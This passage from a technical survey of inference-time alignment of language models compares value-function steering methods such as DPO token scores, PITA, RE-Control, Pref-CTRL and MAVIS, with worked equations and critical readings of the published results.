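The left side depends only on two probabilities, one from the aligned model and one from the reference model. The right side is the change in value when the model adds the token. Over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel and the changes add up to r − η log Z(x), which recovers the DPO reward formula. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derive this result and conclude that DPO learns token scores even though its training data contain only judgements of whole responses.

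A language model's probabilities for the next token must add up to one at every step, so the probabilities of whole responses determine those of every token. Nothing similar connects a reward model's scores for prefixes to its scores for finished responses. But if nobody has judged a response, DPO can leave its probability almost unconstrained, and any error in that probability also affects the token scores.

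Rafailov and colleagues tested whether DPO learns which tokens matter, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries. They changed the salary and the position in a correct summary of a post about a job negotiation. The model's scores changed for the altered words and stayed similar for the rest. The example is encouraging, but the paper doesn't measure how often this happens.

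They also tested beam search, which keeps several promising partial responses at each step instead of one. For a DPO model, the most probable response is also the one with the highest reward minus the drift penalty, so searching for one finds the other. Keeping five partial responses raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries, as judged by GPT-4, by 10 to 15%. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, which suggests that the wider search was selecting responses whose learned scores were too high.

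### Combining two kinds of value function

The difference between a DPO model and its reference model can also steer a third model. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, call this difference an implicit value function, and a network trained to predict rewards an explicit one. Their method uses both. For each token, it adjusts the large model's probabilities with the implicit values from two small models:

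π(token | s) ∝ π_large(token | s) · [π_tuned(token | s) / π_untuned(token | s)]^β

where β sets the strength. After each chunk of several tokens, an explicit value function ranks the partial responses and the software keeps the best ones. The explicit function learns by the same regression as CD-FUDGE.

In tests on film reviews and summaries, explicit values helped more than implicit ones when ranking chunks. On the film reviews, implicit values helped much more when choosing tokens, and explicit ones had little effect. This matches the weak token-by-token results for Controlled Decoding. A likely reason is that one token usually changes the expected reward only slightly, and less than a chunk does, so the error in an explicit prediction can be larger than the difference between candidate tokens. Implicit values measure the effect of each token directly, but their errors may build up when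 added over a long passage.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, the method raised the length-corrected win rate from 19.5% to 26.5% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 25.6% to 33.8% for the larger Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. The explicit value function had learned from the scores of one of the best reward models on RewardBench, so these gains also depended on the quality of those scores.

The software has to run the large model and two small models for every token, and the explicit value function after every chunk. The small models need the same vocabulary as the large one because the formula multiplies their probabilities token by token. Developers who already have a tuned model and its untuned version can use that pair without further training.

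### Learning values directly from preferences

*PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) removes the reward model. Starting from a prefix, the reference model generates one greedy completion, choosing the most probable token at every step, and several random completions. A judge then decides whether each random completion is better than the greedy one.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability P that a completion beats the greedy one reveals its reward:

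r(completion) = r(greedy completion) + log(P / (1 − P))

If we substitute this into the formula for V*, the greedy completion's reward becomes a constant that all candidate tokens share, so it cancels when the model chooses between them. The zero point of the rewards, which comparisons don't determine, therefore doesn't affect the choice.

The exact formula needs the distribution of P over all completions. In practice, PITA's network predicts only the average P and uses it as if every completion had that probability. This can undervalue a prefix that has a rare excellent ending. Suppose the greedy completion passes through prefix B and earns 1. The endings of prefix A beat it with a probability of 0.95 when they earn 4 and 0.27 when they earn 0, for an average of 0.34. Converting that average back to a reward gives A a value of 0.32, below B's value of 1. The optimal values rank A above B,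 so PITA's approximation gets the order wrong here, as does the reference model's average.

Bobbili and colleagues tested PITA on GSM8K with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They compared it with two versions of Q♯, one using true correctness labels and the other using a reward model trained on preferences.

| Method | Correct on one attempt | Correct by majority of eight | Drift (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
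| Reference model | 69.1% | 85.8% | – |
| Q♯ with true labels | 78.4% | 88.1% | 2.65 |
| Q♯ with a learned reward model | 67.2% | 78.1% | 2.48 |
| PITA | 77.1% | 86.2% | 6.15 |

PITA came close to Q♯ on single attempts without seeing the true labels, but it drifted more than twice as far from the reference model. Steering with a learned reward model did worse than not steering at all. The researchers attribute this to unstable reward training, and their results varied greatly with how they trained the reward model. The comparison shows that an intermediate reward model can fail badly, but not that it usually does.

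A simpler task, finding a path in a star graph, shows what value functions can add. Several paths lead out from a central point, and the model has to write the one that reaches a given goal. Models trained to predict the next token learn to pick a first step at random and then follow that path, so with five paths they are right about 20% of the time. PITA, Q♯ and Controlled Decoding all raised this accuracy to at least 97%, while DPO lowered it to 0%. The value function only has to identify the right first step, because the reference model can already follow a path.

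PITA still reduces preferences to one number per prefix, so it can't represent cyclic preferences. In each round, it also needs new judgements of completions from the prefixes the steered model reaches. A language model provided these judgements in the mathematics tests. Asking people would be much slower, and an existing set of comparisons would not contain the completions PITA needs.

### Is the learned score a reward or an advantage?

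So far, we have assumed that people choose between responses by their rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that people may instead judge how good each decision was, given what was possible. The difference matters most when people compare unfinished behaviour, such as the short clips of simulated robots that Christiano and colleagues used.

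Suppose a robot loses one point for each step it takes to reach a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it starts from the same place and takes two steps away. Both clips earn −2. If people compared only the rewards within the clips, they would choose each half the time. But in the second clip the robot wastes two steps and then needs two more to get back to where it started, so it has given up four points compared with the best route. Knox and colleagues call this loss regret. If people follow the Bradley–Terry curve with regret in place of reward, they choose the first clip σ(4) ≈ 98% of the time.

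An action's optimal advantage is the negative of its regret. The best available action has an advantage of zero, and worse actions have negative advantages. If people judge by regret, a model trained on their choices in the usual way learns advantages, even if its developers call them rewards. The researchers cite their earlier finding that regret fitted a set of human preferences better than reward did, though they don't claim that regret describes all human choices.

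An advantage already accounts for the future, so the model can take the action with the highest advantage. Treating exact advantages as rewards and training on their total leads to the same best behaviour, but wastes effort. With learned advantages, it can also cause errors. Adding a constant to every score leaves the predicted choices between clips of equal length unchanged, but can change whether a longer task earns more in total. In small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues found that this could make a trained agent avoid finishing a task, or finish it too soon.

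When two finished responses to the same prompt would each end the conversation, the reward and regret models make identical predictions. Their predictions can differ when the conversation continues. If the student asks for help with an email, the best reply might be to ask which deadline they missed. That question has little use by itself, so a labeller who prefers it is probably thinking of the better email it will lead to. If developers add up the scores of all the replies in a conversation as if they were rewards, they may count that future benefit twice. Adding a constant of +1 to each reply's score would also reward the model for prolonging the conversation. Most RLHF avoids both problems by optimising each reply separately, which Knox and colleagues consider hard to justify if the scores are rewards but correct if they are advantages.

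DPO's token scores are also a kind of advantage, but they can be positive. Because of the drift penalty, they are measured relative to the penalised value of the current prefix rather than the value of the best next token. In the choice between prefixes A and B at η = 1, the penalised value before the choice is 1.51, so A scores 0.34 and B scores −0.51.

The regret model also suggests a more direct way to learn values. An unfinished response has earned no reward yet, so its regret is the value of the prompt minus the value of the response so far. If people judged two unfinished responses by regret, the probability of choosing the first would be σ(V(first) − V(second)), where V assumes the best possible continuation. The PARGS loss has the same form, but its labels come from the finished responses. Rashid and colleagues used these labels because people find it hard to compare incomplete text,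 and most preference datasets contain no such comparisons.

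## How can pairwise preferences be built into a value function that edits hidden states?

Developers can train the value function on comparisons as well as scores by adding a loss that trains it to assign a higher value to the preferred response in each pair than to the rejected one. Pref-CTRL does this for RE-Control, which steers a language model by editing its hidden states. In the published tests, the change raised win rates in every setting, but mostly by less than two percentage points. RE-Control already learned from comparisons indirectly, through its reward model.

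### How RE-Control edits a hidden state

Most token-by-token steering scores candidate tokens and favours the better ones. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, instead use the slope of a value function to change the hidden state from which the model picks the token. In Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on Llama, the last layer produces a list of 4,096 numbers, o, at every token. The model multiplies o by a fixed matrix W to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. RE-Control adds an edit, u, before this step:

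next-token probabilities = softmax(W(o + u))

To train the value function, the unedited model writes one response to each training prompt, and a reward model scores it. The value function is a network of two or three layers that reads o and outputs one number. At the last token its target is the reward. At every earlier token its target is its own prediction for the next state:

loss = average over tokens of (V(oₜ) − targetₜ)²

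Over many passes through the data, information about the reward travels back from the end of the response to the beginning. The trained value function estimates the average reward when the unedited model finishes the response, as does Controlled Decoding. Kong and colleagues could have repeated the process with the edited model's responses, but stopped after one round to keep the model close to its original behaviour.

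When the model answers a user, both networks stay fixed. At each token the software starts with u = 0 and repeats this step:

u ← u + α · (slope of V at o + u)

The slope gives how much the predicted reward would change if each number in the state rose slightly, and α is the step size. For Vicuna-7B, the researchers used 30 steps per token with α = 0.5.

Suppose a tiny model has a state of two numbers, the scores for "Dear Professor" and "Just say". Both are 0, so each opening has a probability of 50%. If the slope is 0.4 for the first number and −0.2 for the second, one step gives u = (0.2, −0.1). If the slope stays the same, five steps give u = (1.0, −0.5), and the probability of "Dear Professor" rises to σ(1.5) ≈ 82%.

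An edit to the last layer affects later text only through the token the model picks. We can therefore rewrite the edit as a change to the token probabilities:

π(token) ∝ π_ref(token) · exp(w_token · u)

where w_token is the row of W for that token. This has the same form as the reweighting rule for steering, with w_token · u in place of the value divided by η. But RE-Control never evaluates the candidate tokens. It finds the direction in which the current state would look more valuable, and favours tokens whose rows point the same way. This should work when states that resemble those in good responses also lead to good next tokens. Training doesn't test that assumption, because the value function sees only states that the unedited model reached.

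Large edits take the state far from anything in the training data. Kong and colleagues found that raising the step size increased the reward at first and then lowered it. With the largest edits, diversity (a measure of how little a text repeats itself) and coherence (the text's similarity to the prompt) fell almost to zero.

In theory the researchers subtract a penalty proportional to the squared size of the edits, and in practice they limit the size and number of steps. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* gives a formula that connects such a penalty to the usual one for drift. If the edit at each token is random, with bell-shaped noise of variance v around an average of u, the KL divergence from the same noise around zero is

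Σ ‖u‖² / (2v)

The text can't drift by more than this amount, because it depends only on the noisy states. That paper's own method generates several responses with noisy states, moves the average edit towards the edits whose responses scored well, and repeats. The researchers report higher rewards than RE-Control without training a value function, but the method must generate and score many complete responses for every prompt.

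### How much do the edits help?

Kong and colleagues tested RE-Control on two datasets. HH-RLHF contains Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless responses. SHP, from Stanford, contains Reddit posts with pairs of comments, where the comment that users rated higher counts as the preferred one. GPT-4 judged whether the model's response was better than the preferred response in the dataset.

| Method | HH-RLHF, Vicuna-7B | SHP, Vicuna-7B | SHP, Llama3-8B | Hours for HH-RLHF |
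|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 57.6% | 40.3% | 56.3% | 0.60 |
| The same edit at every token | 64.3% | 49.3% | 57.0% | 0.65 |
| Reweighting tokens by value | 74.6% | 41.0% | 64.0% | 32.13 |
| RE-Control | 75.6% | 58.0% | 71.0% | 0.85 |
| An instruction in the prompt | 66.0% | 56.6% | 59.6% | 0.69 |
| RE-Control and the instruction | 80.3% | 63.6% | 77.0% | 0.93 |

The third row uses the same kind of value network as RE-Control, so comparing the two shows what editing adds. On HH-RLHF the two methods differed by about three prompts out of 300, but reweighting took 38 times as long because it has to evaluate a new state for each candidate token. Editing did clearly better on SHP.

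A simpler method, a one-sentence instruction describing a helpful, detailed and polite assistant, helped Vicuna-7B on SHP almost as much as RE-Control did. Using both worked best in every column, so the value function must have contributed something the instruction did not.

Other researchers found a similar benefit. In *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025), RE-Control raised the win rate on HH-RLHF from 66.7% to 80.0%, and the paper's own method reached 83.3%. All the win rates there are multiples of one sixtieth, so the comparison may have used few prompts.

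### Adding comparisons to the value function

RE-Control takes only the prompts from SHP and HH-RLHF. It ignores the two responses that come with each prompt and the record of which one people preferred. Pref-CTRL (Ashrafi et al., ACL 2026) uses those responses and preferences.

They pass both responses through the frozen language model and record the hidden state at the last token of each. The value function then produces three values for finished responses: V_w for the preferred response, V_l for the rejected one and V_g for the one the model generated itself. The researchers keep RE-Control's regression loss on the generated response and add two terms:

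margin loss = −log σ(V_w − V_l)

regulariser = (V_g − V_w)²

The margin loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with values in place of rewards. The researchers include the regulariser to protect against over-optimisation. They sum the three losses without weights. The value network has about 34 million parameters, roughly 0.5% as many as the language model. The rule for editing the hidden state stays the same.

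Suppose the value function gives the preferred response 1.0, the rejected one 0.5 and the generated one 0.2, and the reward model gives the generated response 0. Looking only at the final states, the losses are:

- Regression: (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04
- Margin: −log σ(1.0 − 0.5) ≈ 0.47
- Regulariser: (0.2 − 1.0)² = 0.64

The negative slope of each loss shows which way it pushes each value, and how hard:

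| Loss | Push on preferred (1.0) | Push on rejected (0.5) | Push on generated (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Margin | +0.38 | −0.38 | 0 |
| Regulariser | −1.60 | 0 | +1.60 |
| Total | −1.22 | −0.38 | +1.20 |

The regression loss pulls the generated response's value down towards its reward, while the regulariser pulls it up towards the preferred response's value. The regulariser is four times as strong here, so the value rises even though it is already above the reward. The regulariser also pulls the preferred response's value down more strongly than the margin loss pushes it up.

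If each value moves by a tenth of its total push, the preferred response's value falls to 0.88, the rejected one's falls to 0.46, and the generated one's rises to 0.32. The total loss drops from 1.15 to 0.92, but the gap between the preferred and rejected responses shrinks from 0.50 to 0.42. In a real network the three values share weights and can't move independently, so this example shows only the direction of each influence.

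All three losses can approach zero together only if the generated response's value equals its reward, the preferred response's value equals the generated one's, and the rejected response's value is far below both. Such a value function would assign the preferred response no more value than the model's own. It would have learned from the comparison what to avoid, but not how the model could improve on its current answer. Training on many prompts with shared weights won't reach this point exactly, but the regulariser always pushes towards it.

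The published formula also averages the regression loss over all the response's tokens, while the regulariser applies in full to the last token. If the preferred response's value stayed at 1.0, the two losses would balance at 0.5 for a response of one token and at 0.99 for a response of 100 tokens. In long responses, the reward would have little direct influence on the final value.

### Comparisons only reach the final state

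The software edits the state at every token, so steering depends mostly on the values of unfinished responses, but the margin loss applies only to finished ones. Rashid and colleagues showed that a reward model trained with this kind of loss can give unfinished responses any score.

Pref-CTRL avoids the worst of this problem because the regression loss still trains every prefix of the generated response. It trains each prefix's value to match the value of the next state, so the regulariser's effect on the final value also spreads back to the beginning. The margin loss affects prefixes less directly, mainly through the weights that all states share. A network trained to give a low value to a finished response containing dangerous advice may also give low values to states in the middle of similar advice, but no part of the training checks this.

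Developers could apply the margin loss to prefixes of both responses, as PARGS does. This would train the value function on comparisons at the points where it edits, but some of the labels would be wrong.

### Results by judge

Ashrafi and colleagues tested Vicuna-7B and Hermes-3 (an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1) on 1,000 prompts from each dataset. The three judges were Llama-3.3-70B, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained further. Each judge scored the tested model's response and the dataset's preferred response from 1 to 10. The table shows the share of prompts on which the tested model's response won.

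| Dataset and model | Judge | RE-Control | With margin loss only | Pref-CTRL (both losses) | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, Vicuna-7B | Llama | 66.8% | 72.2% | 73.5% | 71.8% |
| SHP, Vicuna-7B | DeepSeek | 66.7% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 70.7% |
| SHP, Vicuna-7B | GPT-5.1 | 53.5% | 50.2% | 53.7% | 56.3% |
| SHP, Hermes-3 | Llama | 79.8% | 80.0% | 80.4% | 83.5% |
| SHP, Hermes-3 | DeepSeek | 74.8% | 77.5% | 76.4% | 79.1% |
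| SHP, Hermes-3 | GPT-5.1 | 60.9% | 59.9% | 61.4% | 65.8% |
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna-7B | Llama | 81.9% | 80.7% | 82.9% | 85.1% |
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna-7B | DeepSeek | 85.4% | 82.5% | 85.6% | 89.0% |
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna-7B | GPT-5.1 | 73.3% | 72.4% | 74.6% | 81.2% |
| HH-RLHF, Hermes-3 | Llama | 85.5% | 86.7% | 85.7% | 86.8% |
| HH-RLHF, Hermes-3 | DeepSeek | 84.0% | 83.7% | 84.3% | 78.7% |
| HH-RLHF, Hermes-3 | GPT-5.1 | 73.1% | 73.2% | 73.6% | 75.8% |

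Pref-CTRL beat RE-Control in all twelve rows, which is some evidence of a real effect. However, the rows cover only four sets of responses, each scored by three judges, and the gains are usually small, with half at 0.5 points or less. The largest gain, from 66.8% to 73.5%, is on SHP with Vicuna-7B and the Llama judge, but the gain on the same responses is only 0.2 points with GPT-5.1 as the judge. The average gain over the four settings is 2.1 points with the Llama judge, 1.4 with the DeepSeek judge and 0.6 with GPT-5.1.

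These averages suggest that part of the improvement comes from qualities that the two Llama-based judges score higher than GPT-5.1 does. All three judges had the same instructions, which included rating the level of detail, so they may have weighted qualities such as detail and caution differently. No people judged the responses, so the results don't show which judge is closest to human opinion.

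The paper marks three gains of 0.2 points as statistically significant, which is hard to explain because 0.2 points is only two prompts out of 1,000. The researchers used a bootstrap test, which repeatedly redraws the prompts at random, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Even if the two methods' results differed only on those two prompts, a redrawn sample would miss both 13.5% of the time. If the results differed on one prompt in ten, which seems more realistic, the gain would have a standard error of about one percentage point. Perhaps the test used the judges' 1-to-10 scores instead of wins and losses. By the usual standard, only the gains of 6.7 and 3.3 points are clearly larger than chance would produce.

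Pref-CTRL also beat best-of-N with all three judges on HH-RLHF with Hermes-3, but so did RE-Control, so the comparisons can't explain that result.

### DPO usually does better

DPO learns from the same pairs by changing the model's weights, and it beat Pref-CTRL in ten of the twelve comparisons. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, DPO led in every setting by 2.2 to 6.6 points. Ashrafi and colleagues conclude that Pref-CTRL matches DPO. That overstates Pref-CTRL's performance, which is still respectable for a method that leaves the language model unchanged.

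In Kong and colleagues' earlier tests on HH-RLHF with Vicuna-7B, RE-Control had a higher GPT-4 win rate than both DPO and PPO, but in the newer tests DPO beat RE-Control according to all three judges. The results may differ because the earlier DPO model learned less from its data. The newer DPO training used a learning rate five times as high, with the same drift penalty and maximum number of steps.

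### What does each loss contribute?

The margin loss is the only new term that uses both responses in a pair, but on its own it raised the win rate by an average of less than 0.1 points. The win rate rose in six rows and fell in six. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the margin loss lowered Vicuna-7B's win rate on SHP from 53.5% to 50.2%.

The researchers report the regulariser on its own only for SHP with Vicuna-7B. Compared with RE-Control, the win rate rose by 1.3 points with the Llama judge but fell by 2.1 with the DeepSeek judge and 1.8 with GPT-5.1. (Some of these percentages, such as 68.07%, are impossible with exactly 1,000 prompts, so this test may have used a different number.)

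Neither loss reliably helps on its own, but together they beat the baseline in every case. Ashrafi and colleagues say that the margin loss can push the values too far apart, which leads to reward hacking, and that the regulariser prevents this. This is plausible, since the margin loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so minimising it always favours a wider gap.

The strength of the edits is a related explanation. If training doubled every value, it would double every slope, which would have the same effect on the hidden state as doubling the step size. Adding a loss can therefore change the strength of the edits without making the value function better at telling good states from bad ones. The researchers used the same step size and number of steps for Pref-CTRL and RE-Control on each dataset. They tested other settings only for Pref-CTRL, and found that its average reward was highest near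 the settings they had chosen. To separate the two explanations, they would have to tune the step size for each value function or compare the methods at the same amount of drift.

### How "scalar" was the baseline?

RE-Control depends on preferences indirectly, although Ashrafi and colleagues present it as a method that learns from individual scores and ignores preferences. Its scores come from UltraRM, a reward model trained on comparisons. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) describe training UltraRM on the UltraFeedback dataset, SHP, OpenAI's summary comparisons and Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. Pref-CTRL takes its pairs from SHP and HH-RLHF, which contains the same helpfulness comparisons as well as comparisons for harmlessness.

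The additional datasets made UltraRM more accurate. A version trained only on UltraFeedback predicted 68.4% of the preferences in SHP's test set, and the full version predicted 73.7%. On the helpfulness data, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 71.0%. RE-Control's value function therefore already receives information from these comparisons through the single score UltraRM gives each response. If UltraRM agrees with about 74% of SHP's labels, the margin loss can correct UltraRM's ranking on only the remaining quarter or so, and some of those labels are noise.

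The margin loss may add more on harmlessness than on helpfulness, since UltraRM's listed training data includes only the helpfulness part of Anthropic's comparisons. The paper's examples fit this idea. When a mechanic asks for ways to cheat customers, RE-Control suggests telling them their car needs a new transmission, while Pref-CTRL refuses and suggests honest ways to earn more. The researchers chose these examples, though, and the average gains on HH-RLHF were small.

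For HH-RLHF, Kong and colleagues used a reward model trained with a pairwise loss on that dataset's own comparisons. Ashrafi and colleagues replaced it with UltraRM, so their baseline may have captured harmlessness less well than the original RE-Control did. A comparison using the original reward model would show whether the margin loss still helps when the scores already reflect the dataset's preferences.

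Pref-CTRL also trains on more text than RE-Control, because it adds the hidden states of two more responses for each prompt. The researchers didn't test scoring these responses with UltraRM and using them in the ordinary regression loss, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the comparisons and how much from the extra responses.

### The same model trains and scores

The paper's other main measure, average reward, rose in all four settings, but UltraRM assigned those rewards too. A value function trained to predict UltraRM's scores should lead the model to responses that UltraRM scores highly, whether or not they are better.

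Average reward and win rate can rank methods differently, as in the HH-RLHF results with Vicuna-7B. DPO had an average reward of −5.59, lower than Pref-CTRL's −5.29 and RE-Control's −5.41, yet all three judges gave DPO a higher win rate than Pref-CTRL.

The reward gains over RE-Control were also modest, from 0.05 to 0.20. If every response had improved by the same amount, UltraRM's scores would predict that people choose the new response over the old one 51% to 55% of the time.

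Ashrafi and colleagues report no results for the unsteered models, so we can't tell from their table how much steering helped in total or what share of the benefit came from the comparisons. Results from Kong and colleagues suggest the share is small, because RE-Control raised Vicuna-7B's win rate by about 18 points on each dataset. We can't use their figures to calculate either amount exactly, because the papers used different judges and their rewards also differ. On SHP, UltraRM gave Vicuna-7B with RE-Control an average of −5.38 in one paper and −2.65 in the other.

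Both papers also report gains on datasets outside the training data. For the datasets used in training, the evidence supports a small improvement over RE-Control from the two losses together, but does not show that the pairwise format causes it.

### Training the edits directly on preferences

Developers can also skip the value function and derive the edits directly from the comparisons. The simplest such edit is a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the hidden state, which BiPO trains on preference pairs. PaLRS extracts such vectors from preference pairs without any training, and its reported results on mathematics and programming match or exceed DPO's. RAHF also works with preference-related hidden states, but it requires fine-tuning the language model, and avoiding that is one of the main advantages of steering.

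*Direct Hidden-State Alignment* presents a more selective method, which edits only the few parts of the network that matter most for a given preference. To find them, the researchers switch off one part at a time, such as an attention head (a unit that gathers information from earlier tokens), and measure how much the model's preference for the desired response changes. They then train the edits, each of which is either a fixed vector or a simple function of the current state.

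The training loss has the same form as DPO's, with the unedited model as the reference model, but training adjusts only the edits. The edits have between 256 and 16,384 parameters in total, compared with about 34 million for Pref-CTRL's value function. They also require no gradient steps while the model generates text.

When the response score comes from the probability of the whole response, every token in both responses contributes to the loss, so the comparison trains the edits throughout the text, not just at the last token as in Pref-CTRL. But a fixed vector can't adapt to the current state, and adapting seemed important in Kong and colleagues' tests.

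The researchers compared the methods on summaries of 512 Reddit posts. A judge model chose between each summary and one written by a person, with the pair shown in both orders.

| Method | Win rate with GPT-J-6B | Win rate with LION-Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.4% | 71.4% |
| BiPO | 51.9% | 78.0% |
| Direct edits at every token | 61.7% | 79.1% |
| Direct edits to the prompt only | 52.8% | 82.8% |
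| DPO | 62.1% | 84.7% |

The direct edits came close to DPO and did better than BiPO, although the best place to apply them depended on the model. The methods didn't have equal training data or computation, so the table is a better guide to what each can achieve than to how efficient each is. Adding the edits to the GPT-J model already trained with DPO raised its win rate from 62.1% to 68.6%, which suggests that editing can complement ordinary training.

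BiPO did better on a test in which the model had to answer from a supplied text that contradicted what it had learned in training. With Llama-3-8B, direct edits at every token led the model to mention the right answer 81.9% of the time, but it never gave that answer alone, as the stricter measure required. Limiting the edits to the prompt tokens raised exact answers to 64.7%, while BiPO reached 70.8%. An edit that continues after the model has answered may prevent it from stopping, and any method that intervenes at every token runs this risk.

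These experiments did not include RE-Control or Pref-CTRL, and Ashrafi and colleagues did not test BiPO or direct edits, so it is still unclear whether comparisons are more useful for training a value function or for training the edits themselves. A value function is more practical in that it can learn from any reward, including a program's check of an answer, while the pairwise methods need a preferred and a rejected response for each prompt.

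## How can value functions balance different human objectives?

Developers can train one value function per objective and add their predictions together, with weights that the user chooses when the model answers. One unchanged language model can then serve people who want different balances, and in published tests this has worked about as well as fine-tuning. The sum is only an approximation. When objectives conflict, it is too high for partial responses that can end well for either objective but not for both.

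### Labels for each objective

Each objective needs its own labels. Labellers can answer separate questions about the same pair of responses. PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset built around risky requests, has one label for the more helpful response in each pair and another for the more harmless one. A detailed answer to a dangerous question may be labelled more helpful than a refusal but less harmless, whereas a single overall preference would record only one winner. Labellers can also rate each response on several qualities, as they did for HelpSteer2. These ratings preserve how much two responses differ on each quality.

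Many of these labels come from models. In *UniARM*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) took response pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, scored them with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and recorded the higher-scoring response as the winner on each objective. Labelling this way is cheap, and a developer with a reward model for humour can use it to label any existing responses. But the labels contain the reward models' mistakes, and in *UniARM* the same reward models also judged the results.

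Most preference datasets contain only one overall choice per pair. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, try to work out from such data how much each objective matters for a given prompt. They score the preferred response with several reward models and turn the scores into weights:

weight of objective k = exp(r_k / τ) / Σⱼ exp(r_j / τ)

where τ controls how far the weights favour the highest score. If the preferred answer scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, then with τ = 1 the weights are 73% and 27%. A small network learns to predict these weights from the prompt, so users don't have to set them.

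The formula's weights depend on the zero point of a reward model's scores, which is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every harmlessness score would change the weights to 50% each, although no one's preferences had changed. The formula also ignores the rejected response. If both responses are equally harmless, harmlessness can't explain the choice, however high their scores are. Using the difference between the two responses' scores would avoid both problems.

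This method finds weights for objectives that developers have already defined. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that fits several scoring functions to divided votes. Their method could also find the objectives themselves, but someone would still have to work out what each function measures.

### One value model per objective

MAVIS trains a separate value model for each objective. Each one starts from TinyLlama, a language model with about 1.1 billion parameters.

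To create the training data, the reference model generates several openings for each prompt, then several continuations of each opening, and so on until every branch is a complete response. The branches split at random points, so the value model is trained on prefixes of every length. A reward model's score for each complete response serves as that response's target, and the target for each prefix is the average of its immediate continuations' targets. Suppose "Dear Professor" has two continuations. Both endings of the first score 1.6, and the endings of the second score 1.6 and 0.5. The continuations then have targets of 1.6 and 1.05, so the target for "Dear Professor" is about 1.33.

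Carleton and colleagues chose these averages because the reward of a single ending is a noisy target and training a network on its own predictions can be unstable. In the first round, the same responses work for every objective, since each reward model can score them.

The value model then steers the reference model, the steered model writes new branching responses, and the value model trains on those. The earlier prefix A leads to a reward of 4 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so its value after the first round is 0.4. With η = 1, its value after the second round is 3.43, or the optimal 1.85 if the developer subtracts the drift penalty. MAVIS makes this penalty optional and lets the developer set its size.

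Repeating the process also makes good but rare responses common enough to learn from. Q♯ can calculate optimal values from the reference model's responses alone, but it may need very many of them before the best endings appear. Carleton and colleagues prove that, if the values are exact, each round either improves the steered model or leaves it unchanged. The proof covers a single objective in an idealised setting with endless episodes, so it supports retraining but doesn't guarantee that a learned value model will improve.

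At each token, the software takes the most likely candidates and combines their values using the user's weights λ:

π(token | s) ∝ π_ref(token | s) · exp(Σₘ λₘ Vₘ(s + token) / η)

Suppose two tokens are equally likely under the reference model. The first has a value of 2 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness, and the second has 1 and 1.5. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, the totals are 1.7 and 1.1, and at η = 0.5 the probability of the first token rises from 50% to 77%. If the user swaps the weights, it falls to 23%. Users could not reweight the objectives this way in Pref-CTRL, because its several losses produce a single value.

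### How well does MAVIS work?

Carleton and colleagues compared MAVIS with several methods that fine-tune the language model. Using Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, they measured helpfulness, harmlessness and humour on HH-RLHF, and quality and factual accuracy on summaries. MAVIS had a better Pareto front than two methods that fine-tune one model per objective and then combine the models. It also matched or exceeded models trained with PPO on a fixed weighted sum of the objectives, an approach that needs a new training run for each set of weights.

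On single objectives, MAVIS had a higher average reward than PPO in eight of ten cases and drifted less in six. This is partly because the researchers kept adding training rounds until, on the test prompts, MAVIS beat the baselines with similar or lower drift. Helpfulness on the 7B model took four rounds, harmlessness three and humour two. A fair test would have used separate prompts to decide when to stop training.

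Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba, also compared the responses when helpfulness and harmlessness had equal weights.

| Opponent | MAVIS win rate, 7B model | MAVIS win rate, 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective decoding (mixes the predictions of tuned models) | 56.5% | 59.5% |
| Rewarded soups (averages the parameters of tuned models) | 67.5% | 62% |
| MOODPO (one tuned model that reads the weights in its prompt) | 35.5% | 62% |

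The judge compared responses to only 100 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. The standard error is therefore up to five points, and the results against multi-objective decoding could be due to chance. MOODPO clearly won with the 7B model, but it responded much less to changes in the weights, so its advantage may not hold for other weightings.

Training MAVIS takes about as much compute as training the alternatives. For the two summary objectives on the 13B model, it took 19.3 GPU-hours, compared with just under 17 for PPO. MAVIS generates answers more slowly than rewarded soups, which run only one model. To speed this up, the researchers trained one network to imitate all three value models for HH-RLHF, and it still achieved a higher combined reward than rewarded soups for five of the six sets of weights they tried. To add an objective, developers have to train only one new small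 model.

### Why optimal values don't add up

For whole responses, combining objectives is simple. The best model for the weighted reward multiplies the reference probability by exp(Σ λₘRₘ/η), which is exact. MAVIS carries this over to prefixes by adding the optimal values for each objective. But the optimal value of the combined reward is

V*(s) = η log E_ref[exp(Σₘ λₘRₘ / η) | s]

and this is generally not the weighted sum of the separate optimal values.

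Suppose η = 1 and the user gives helpfulness and harmlessness equal weights. One prefix leads equally often to a detailed but risky answer, with rewards of 4 and 0, or to a refusal, with rewards of 0 and 4. Another prefix always leads to a careful answer that scores 3 on both. For the first prefix, the two optimal values are the same:

V*(helpfulness) = V*(harmlessness) = log(0.5 · e⁴ + 0.5 · e⁰) ≈ 3.33

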